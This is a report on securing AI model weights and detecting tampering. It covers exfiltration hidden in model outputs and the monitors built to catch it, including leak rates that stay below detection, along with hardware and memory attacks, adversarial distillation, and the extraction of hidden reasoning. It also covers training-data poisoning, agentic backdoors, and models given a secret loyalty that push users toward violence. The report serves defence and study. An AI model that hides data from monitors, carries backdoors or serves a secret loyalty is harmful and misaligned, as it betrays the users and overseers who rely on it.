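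The headline sixteenfold compression is measured against 16-bit weights, but the result behind it used 1.15 bits per parameter, which is closer to fourteenfold. For the trillion-parameter example, sixteenfold compression would cut the 23 days to about 35 hours, and the tested setting would cut it to 40 hours. If a lab already stores its weights at 8 bits, the ratio is half as large, but the compressed file is the same size, so it takes just as long to send.

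The table applies the tested settings to the example. The scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 1 MB per second | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 23 days | The original model |
| 3.01 | 376 GB | 4.4 days | Qwen2-7B scored 65.5, down from 70.5 |
| 1.52 | 190 GB | 53 hours | Qwen2-7B scored 48.5, down from 70.5 |
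| 1.15 | 144 GB | 40 hours | Qwen2-1.5B scored 54.9, down from 56.5 |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 20 hours | Qwen2-1.5B scored 48.4, down from 56.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | Llama-3-70B's weights stayed close to the originals, with no test of its answers |

After compression, the small model held up well on the exam but less well at predicting text. At 1.15 bits, it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average than the original did. The larger Qwen2-7B did much worse, and at 1.52 bits it scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download for free. Qwen2-7B had a twentieth as much repair training, so more training might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

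Brown and colleagues also say that compression of 100 times or more may be possible. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not run full evaluations of the models. In one family of models, the match improved with model size, which is a reason to worry about frontier models. But a small average error in the weights does not guarantee good answers, and nobody has published a test of this method on a model with close to a trillion parameters.

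They then estimated how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4 by hiding the weights in its answers. They assumed 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts under the attacker's control, and hidden data making up a tenth of what those accounts receive. With text alone, their formula gives 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With 32-fold compression, the time falls to 188 days, and if each account also receives one image a day, it falls to less than four days.

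They assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives the text-only theft about a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected without compression and about an 83% chance with it. The comparison is more useful than the percentages, because the daily detection rate is a guess and 32-fold compression is harsher than any setting they tested on the exam. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the model on the lab's own servers, which might give the intruder away.

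### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. One retrains the model so that its weights have fewer regular patterns and are harder to compress. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%.

Another defence is to switch at regular intervals between different sets of weights that produce exactly the same model, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. But the researchers found that a thief can use standard matrix algebra to convert the pieces to a common form. They recovered a working layer with only tens of training steps, although rebuilding the whole model at once was much harder. The defence may add some work for a thief, but a lab can't rely on it alone.

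The third defence is a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records which copy they came from and when. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training. They considered it the most attractive of the three defences because it is effective and uses few resources. A lab could use it to trace a stolen copy to a particular data centre and help prove ownership, but it does not prevent theft. The reported test covered ordinary retraining, but not deliberate attempts to remove the mark or the severe compression that the same researchers expect a thief to use.

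### Checking that answers are genuine

If a thief can hide weights in ordinary-looking answers, the lab needs a way to tell whether an answer came from the model. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers on a separate, trusted machine.

To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token and uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the lab can record. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second machine should pick the same tokens. An attacker who changes tokens to carry hidden data will cause mismatches.

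Even uncompromised machines sometimes produce different tokens from the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result, and with it which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. The verifier therefore estimates how likely an uncompromised machine would be to produce each token. It labels unlikely tokens "suspicious" if they were among the model's top-ranked options and "dangerous" if they were not.

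Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because the verifier can process the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. The lab also needs to check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the 30-billion-parameter model, they calculated that the hidden capacity of its answers fell below 0.5%, which would slow an attacker by a factor of more than 200. That capacity is an upper limit on what any attacker could send without producing tokens that the verifier rejects, so a real attacker would probably send less. They estimate that sending out a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

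That estimate does not allow for compression. In the trillion-parameter example, 0.5% of 4 terabytes is 20 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the full file would take 100 days to leave, but the version compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter would take about a week. Both figures assume that the attacker controls every server and can collect every answer, which would be very difficult. Even so, a lab should base its response time on the smallest useful version of its model, since a thief would send that instead of the full file.

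The false alarm rate matters just as much, and the paper gives it as below 1 in 100 in the abstract but 1 in 10,000 in the introduction. If a lab checked every token from a service that writes a trillion a day, the first rate would produce up to 10 billion false flags a day and the second 100 million. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how a security team should combine these flags into a decision.

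*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows how much depends on that decision. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also contributed to the earlier paper. The simplest policy is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. In the new paper's simulated streams of 250 responses, this policy flagged nearly every honest stream. It also missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the random seed, because that attacker's tokens fell into the milder "suspicious" category. These results are consistent with the earlier limit on capacity, but that limit protects a lab only if someone also counts the suspicious tokens.

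Their own test gathers evidence over many responses. They first measure how often honest responses contain mismatches of various sizes. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every response, by more than 1 if unusual mismatches appear and by less than 1 otherwise. The rules for these multipliers ensure that honest traffic does not raise the score on average. Ville's inequality, a mathematical result, therefore limits an honest server's chance of reaching a score of 200 to at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in the initial measurements, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

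In every simulated stream on four models, this monitor caught the attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. It raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. On one model, the monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 responses. On another, whose honest mismatches were larger, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token within the same number of responses.

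At that undetected rate, a trillion tokens a day would carry about 3.8 gigabytes. The full 2-terabyte file would take more than 17 months to leak, and the 144-gigabyte version about 38 days. The streams tested were short, so longer monitoring might catch such a leak. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method slows bulk theft but does not protect small secrets. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 10,000 tokens, so a lab should keep the keys to its backups off the machines that serve customers.

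### What the verifier takes for granted

All of this depends on a part of the lab that the intruder has not reached. The verifier must run code that has not been tampered with, and the log must record every outgoing message exactly as sent. The attacker must not be able to choose the random seeds or predict which answers the lab will check. Every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Rinberg and colleagues suggest ways to meet these conditions, such as having independent teams run several verifiers, but someone who could break into the serving machines might break into the verifier as well.

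The method checks only the model's answers, so it does not cover stolen hardware, developers' computers, backups or side channels (signals such as the timing of replies). It also does not detect someone training another model on genuine answers, because nothing is wrong with the answers themselves. The prototype used standard token-by-token generation, while many commercial services use a small helper model to speed up generation. Rinberg and colleagues think their method can be extended to such systems, though some versions would leave more room for hidden data.

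### Protecting weights in memory

Limits on outgoing data are designed for cases where an intruder can already read the weights. Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, is meant to prevent intruders from reading them. It relies on a protected area of the chip called a trusted execution environment, which both the main processor and the accelerator can have. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators support this protection, which encrypts data as it travels between the processor and the accelerator. It also shuts out the cloud company's management software, so an administrator there can't simply read the model.

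The accelerator's own memory usually stays unencrypted even then. Jain and colleagues explain that the model reads its weights constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much, so the hardware only controls who may read this memory. Physical attack is therefore the main gap in this protection, because someone who can attach instruments to the accelerator may be able to bypass the controls and recover the weights.

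The protected area also has to cover every machine that handles the weights. Jain and colleagues note that one unprotected machine in a group breaks the guarantee, and that the protection does not extend to ordinary network links between racks. They say the protection adds a delay of about 10% to 20%, and that most models run without this protection. It also doesn't help much if the attacker controls the program inside the protected area, because that program has to read the weights to work.

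Even so, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and a purpose-built, tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth.

Published attacks show what can happen without this protection. In Hermes, researchers rebuilt a neural network exactly from recorded traffic between a computer and its accelerator. In TunnelS, a machine that took no part in running the model read the accelerator's memory at high speed without interrupting the service. Both attacks are easier because standard software stores a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, so a raw copy of the memory reveals where each layer begins and ends.

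CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random sequence, scatters their pieces around the accelerator's memory, and fills spare capacity on the connection to slow down anyone copying the contents. The model still works normally because its own software keeps a map of where everything is.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. Using a copy of the accelerator's memory, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It made the model slower to load but did not slow its answers.

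The Hermes test was weaker evidence, because the researchers simulated the recorded traffic and used a small image classifier instead of a language model. CloakLM cut the accuracy of the rebuilt classifier from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

CloakLM does not encrypt anything, so a thief who copies the memory still has all the pieces. In the main test, the simulated thief tried different orders until one reproduced a known answer. A thief who could match the pieces by their contents might do better. Jain and colleagues say that they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible, and that determined attackers may find a way around the defence.

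They also assume that the computer running the model is secure, whereas output verification assumes that an attacker already controls that computer. A lab worried about both a compromised server and a spy in the data centre would need both kinds of defence.

### Hardware that arrives compromised

A supplier could also hide a circuit that leaks weights in the hardware before the lab receives it. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a circuit that leaks a model's weights through a device's normal Wi-Fi transmissions. A nearby receiver collected the weights while the device continued to work as usual. The circuit added only about 1% to the chip's logic, which would make it hard to find.

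In the experiment on small wireless devices, the researchers leaked four small models, the largest in under two hours on a good connection. Their prototype left out the AI accelerator and supplied the weights from outside, so it tested the hidden transmission but not the complete theft.

The same method would be far too slow for a frontier model. It leaks one byte per transmission, so a 2-terabyte file would need 2 trillion transmissions, which would take more than six years even at 10,000 per second. Compression would shorten this, but a data centre can also keep wireless devices away from its servers. The more serious concern for a lab is that a chip's designer or manufacturer could add a circuit that reads weights directly from memory, where software checks would not detect it. The circuit would still need a fast outside connection to get a large model out, so limits on that connection,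 enforced by separate hardware from another supplier, could hold it back.

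## Does guarding the weights matter if a model's abilities can be copied another way?

A lab could keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose most of its lead. Rivals can ask its model millions of questions and train their own models on the answers. Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. Within months, another developer may publish an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with similar abilities. On this view, a thief who spends a year and $10 million stealing a model gets something that will soon be free, and a lab gains very little by spending heavily to stop the theft.

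Each of these claims is partly true. How much they weaken the case for weight security depends on how good the copies are and how long the lab's lead would have lasted anyway.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer assembles a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty code. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning, until the student's answers resemble the teacher's. The developer never accesses the teacher's weights, so encrypted memory and limits on outgoing data don't prevent distillation.

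Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. The dispute is about copying without permission, which the industry calls adversarial distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes three ways to use a teacher model besides having the student imitate its answers. The teacher can invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is most useful for long tasks, because only a very capable model can judge, for example, whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another programming language. A student trained this way also learns from its own attempts, so it does more than imitate the teacher.

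The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that how good the student model becomes depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has for training.

The most valuable output is usually the written reasoning that customers never see. Many models produce this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which doesn't show the student how to reach it. The chain of thought shows which approaches the teacher tried, where it found a mistake and how it checked the result. Because the student learns token by token, it can learn every step of the solution from thousands of tokens of reasoning. Labs therefore tend to hide the full reasoning and show users a summary.

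### The warning about six Chinese companies

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

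According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, mainly to improve its models' reasoning.

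Anthropic had earlier attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. CNAS cites an outside estimate that they totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's R1 used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. If the three companies had split the Claude tokens evenly, each would have had roughly 8 to 20 times as many as R1 used.

Some details of the advisory are less convincing. The agencies include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release it until late September 2025. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and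 experiments.

In July, Moonshot denied that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was too soon to know if the Chinese company had copied OpenAI's models this way. In September, OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a July campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the campaign involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI was not sure that everyone involved belonged to a single group, and did not say how many requests succeeded. Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

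The accusers are competitors of these companies and agencies of a rival government. Still, several labs have reported similar campaigns from their own records, which is good evidence that large-scale copying took place. There is much less evidence of how far the copying helped. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the data nor the original models, and that the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers that distillation works, since competitive companies would hardly put this much effort into something useless. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't show whether distillation saves a company a month or a year.

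### Keeping the reasoning hidden

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes an internal study that tried to measure how much a student model gains from seeing its teacher's hidden reasoning. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what a user normally sees: the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning, and its use of tools. The other also received the teacher's exact reasoning. The training tasks covered programming and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to know how much the student would also learn about carrying out cyberattacks.

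The results were mixed, according to *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, from the Spanish news site OKDIARIO. After supervised fine-tuning, the student model that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better than the one trained on ordinary visible output. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the other student did better. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. That may be right for attackers with the most computing power, but the study also suggests that a copier can reproduce much of a model's ability without the hidden reasoning.

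OpenAI also tested its defences with automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. At those rates, the 16,000 requests in the July campaign would have recovered about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. For attacks on the reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

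OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose the attacks. A determined rival will look for methods that OpenAI did not think of, and outsiders have already found some. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw that let them move reasoning between OpenAI's models, which could have made distillation cheaper. In early July, other researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but they could no longer do so after the companies had acknowledged their report.

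A lab also has to stop people from collecting ordinary answers in bulk, which is harder because selling answers is its business. The agencies suggest watching for accounts that run day and night, or new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. But when a customer uses a model through a cloud company, that company handles the request and may have promised to keep it private from the model's developer. If a copier spreads requests across several services, each service has only a small part of the evidence.

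The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers and doesn't know why. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the general problem as a contest between a teacher that must stay useful and a student that adapts to its defences. The outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate.

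### Ideas are harder to lock up than files

A rival can also copy a lab's methods and use them to build its own model. Even if a limit on outgoing data delays a file of weights for weeks, a page of text explaining a new training method would get through in a fraction of a second, and a researcher who remembers the method could share it without using the network.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' July 2026 report on algorithmic insights starts from RAND's 38 ways to steal weights and adds six for insights. The additions include using what former employees know, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing a secret out of someone in conversation. The study's 20 experts worried most about human intelligence operations and careless talk. They judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the lab's mistakes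 than on the attacker's skill.

RAND's rules for protecting weights begin to fail for ideas as early as SL2, which has labs keep weights only on servers, not laptops. Researchers need to keep ideas on their laptops, discuss them in meetings and remember them. An internal coding assistant that can read all of a lab's code may also reveal a secret to an employee who isn't authorized to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five attacker classes that RAND uses. Each level adds to RAND's measures for weights.

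| Level | Examples of what it adds for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private copies of AI models for internal tests, intrusion detection on key computers |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal secrecy labels, separate compartments for different secrets, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, compulsory holidays to expose irregularities |
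| ISL5 | No one with access to more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Few researchers would accept ISL5 conditions, and the lab's research might suffer too, since good research often combines ideas from several areas. The experts disagreed about whether such measures justify the lost productivity. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought the physical measures were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

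So the objection is right that ideas will leak more easily than weights. But stolen weights also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so a lab that wants to protect its ideas has to protect its weights too.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models limit how long these secrets stay valuable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. It measured the lag differently each time, so the gap may not have closed that fast.

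An average lag can also hide large differences between skills. CNAS observes that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on tests of abstract reasoning. This could be because distillation transfers technical skills more easily, or because Chinese developers concentrate on skills that earn money. In either case, a lab that wants to know how long others will take to match a dangerous ability needs to measure the lag for that ability, since a small lag in ordinary programming does not prove a small lag in finding and exploiting software flaws.

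Blocking distillation might lengthen the lag, if open-weight developers depend on it as heavily as the US agencies believe. But it would also increase the need for weight security, because stolen weights would be worth more to a thief who had fewer other ways to catch up.

### What a copy lacks

A distilled student model learns mainly what its developer asks the teacher model about. If the prompts cover programming and mathematics, the teacher's other skills may transfer poorly. The result also depends on the student's own pretraining, so a weak model does not become a frontier model just by training on a frontier model's answers.

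The teacher's refusals also limit what can be copied. A commercial model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack or a dangerous pathogen, so a copier gets few examples of such help. This protection is incomplete. OpenAI warns that a student trained on many harmless programming and defensive security answers may learn skills that also work for attacks.

Most importantly, distilling a model requires access to its answers, and a lab may use a new model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Outsiders cannot distil such a model, and no public release has shown rivals what it can do, but an intruder could still steal its weights.

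A thief who takes the weights gets the complete model at once, including skills that nobody has discovered yet, and can train away its refusals. The thief can also distil the stolen model without account limits or altered answers, and read all of its reasoning. But copying through the public service has one advantage over theft, which is that the model runs on the lab's computers, whereas a thief has to supply their own. This matters to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

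### The case for open weights

People who favour open weights would add that a lab's lead is not always worth protecting. Published weights let independent researchers study a model directly, and let a hospital use one without sending patients' records to an outside company. They also make smaller companies and countries less dependent on a few large labs, and defenders can use open models too. If a similar model will be freely available in three months, strict secrecy slows research and concentrates power while only briefly delaying the spread of the model's abilities.

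This is a strong argument for most models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights labs should share, and they say the effect of spreading broad AI improvements is highly contested. They point out that a better method of medical reasoning carries very different risks from one that makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction.

The case for publishing weights doesn't justify letting people steal them, because a developer who plans to publish can first test the model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if the results are bad. A thief can take the model before the developer has made that choice. Published weights also reach everyone at the same time, while stolen ones give the thief an advantage.

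### What three, six or twelve months would buy

The value of a stolen model depends on when it is stolen. Suppose a lab uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and the lag is the time from that release until an equally good open-weight model appears. The table shows how many months a thief would have the stolen model before others could download one as good.

| Lag after release | Theft when training ends | Theft on release day | Theft three months after release |
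|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 6 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |

If a free equivalent appears three months after a model's release, a lab gains little by spending heavily to keep the model's weights secret, unless the model is dangerous enough for three months to matter. Slowing a thief down may be enough, because a theft that starts on release day and takes 100 days would finish after the free equivalent has appeared. Compressing the weights could make the theft much faster, though. Unreleased models still need strong protection, as does any model an attacker might want to alter.

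A lag of six months gives a thief time to use a stolen model and everyone else time to prepare for when its abilities become common. If the model is good at finding software flaws, companies can use those months to fix their products. Protection against criminal groups and ordinary state operations (SL3 and SL4) is much easier to justify with a lag this long, at least for models with dangerous abilities.

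If downloadable models lag by twelve months, the objection is much weaker. A rival could run the stolen model for a year, use it to train a successor, and still be ahead of anything available for download. A state might then consider stealing the model a top priority, and the years of preparation for SL5 would start to look reasonable.

These numbers are based on every month being equally valuable, which would stop being true if models began to do much of the work of AI research. If a model doubled the speed of research, a thief with three months' exclusive use could do work that would previously have taken six months, and could use the results to build a better model before the free equivalent became available. For a lab close to that point, even a three-month lag could justify protection that would be excessive for an ordinary chatbot.

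## How could an attacker alter a model instead of stealing it?

A stolen model loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally good one, but an altered model can become more valuable to the attacker as its owner keeps running it and more people rely on it. The owner may never learn of the change, because nothing is missing and the model still passes its usual tests.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Labs measure their models' performance constantly, so they have a fair chance of noticing sabotage. Subversion can be much harder to spot. Ordinary tests can detect a political slant, but a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to help a particular person or government, even without a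 trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme like this, but that models may develop them soon.

In an invented scenario set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison a coding agent so that it writes exploitable flaws into American software. The lab finds out nine months later, when the agent has written so much code that nobody can separate the safe parts from the rest. The scenario is speculative, but it illustrates why a lab that discovers tampering has to doubt everything the model has produced. Theft doesn't create this problem, because the lab's own copy still works as intended.

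### From the training data to the finished service

Outsiders write most of a model's training data, so an attacker can add to it without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this let users get past the model's safeguards. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes public comment and discussion pages as another possible route. It also presents a way to estimate how much planted text survives a lab's collection and filtering, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. Labs buy some of the data for later stages of training from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

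Training code determines which data the model sees and which answers earn a reward. A small change could switch off a filter or reward the wrong behaviour. An attacker needs access to the lab or one of its software suppliers to do this, and a reviewer might notice the change. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main danger, but attackers can also combine methods. In their story, the attackers first steal employees' logins to study the lab's data filters, then write poisoned data that will get past them.

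Once training ends, an attacker who can write to the lab's storage could replace the weights with an altered copy. *SilentCall* (2026) shows that a small amount of retraining can make an agent with open weights work normally until the date it receives falls in 2026, then also send out the user's credentials. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this kind of tampering, because the attacker is changing a file inside the lab.

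An attacker who broke into the software that serves the model could change its answers without touching the weights. They could add hidden instructions to customers' requests, edit the replies or send some customers to a different model. The output checks that Rinberg and colleagues designed to detect theft would also detect edited replies, since a second machine would not reproduce them when it reran the request. But the checks would not detect hidden instructions added before the system recorded the request.

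AI agents now write much of the code used at all of these stages. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, who said AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. An attacker who subverts a lab's coding agent could therefore reach the lab's data filters, training code and serving software together. An agent may also act against its instructions without an attacker, which is a different problem.

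### The 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment until then on poisoning pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that the researchers could measure without further training.

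The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data instead, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

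The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a lab's filters would have removed them. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

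### Poison that survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

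One version used a rare string of characters as its trigger, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other used ordinary text that would appear in the target's own requests. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
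|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the attack as a success if it works at least once in 32 attempts overstates how well it would work on a single request, but a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command. They also scored about as well as clean models on standard tests, so a lab that measured only capability would not have detected the poisoning.

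This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. It used roughly 500,000, or 0.1% of the data, compared with 250 in the earlier study. With only 2,500 documents containing the rare string, the success rate on the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, though the exact figure is uncertain because the test used a single training run. The attack grew stronger with model size across the three models tested. If that trend continued, frontier models would be more vulnerable than any model in the experiment, but it is unclear whether it would.

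More complicated behaviour also seems to take more data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three open models to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did this in about 70% of the relevant test conversations, but in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. The training file contained about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 examples to install in the same kind of model.

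### Looking for what someone planted

The most obvious check is to question the model and watch how it behaves. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways to do this, with 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge. The auditors found nothing until they knew which politician to ask about, and even then no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals. The loyalty was unusually narrow, so the results may apply less to broader loyalties, which would show up in more situations.

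Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each dataset were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three conversations got the highest rating and one of them was poisoned. These are tiny samples, but one bad example can be enough to start an investigation.

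A more careful attacker can defeat this kind of inspection. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the poison builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Checking examples one at a time can also mislead. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to install a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task, because the clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was what mattered.

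An auditor with access to the weights can search for the trigger itself. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and tested several search methods. The best one ranked the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by their effect, and the real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This test was easier than a real audit, because a real auditor could not be sure that the trigger was on the list. In one of the models, 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so ranking first was meaningless. Methods that built candidate triggers from scratch never found the planted one.

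Microsoft has a scanner that looks for backdoors without needing to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. It may therefore miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

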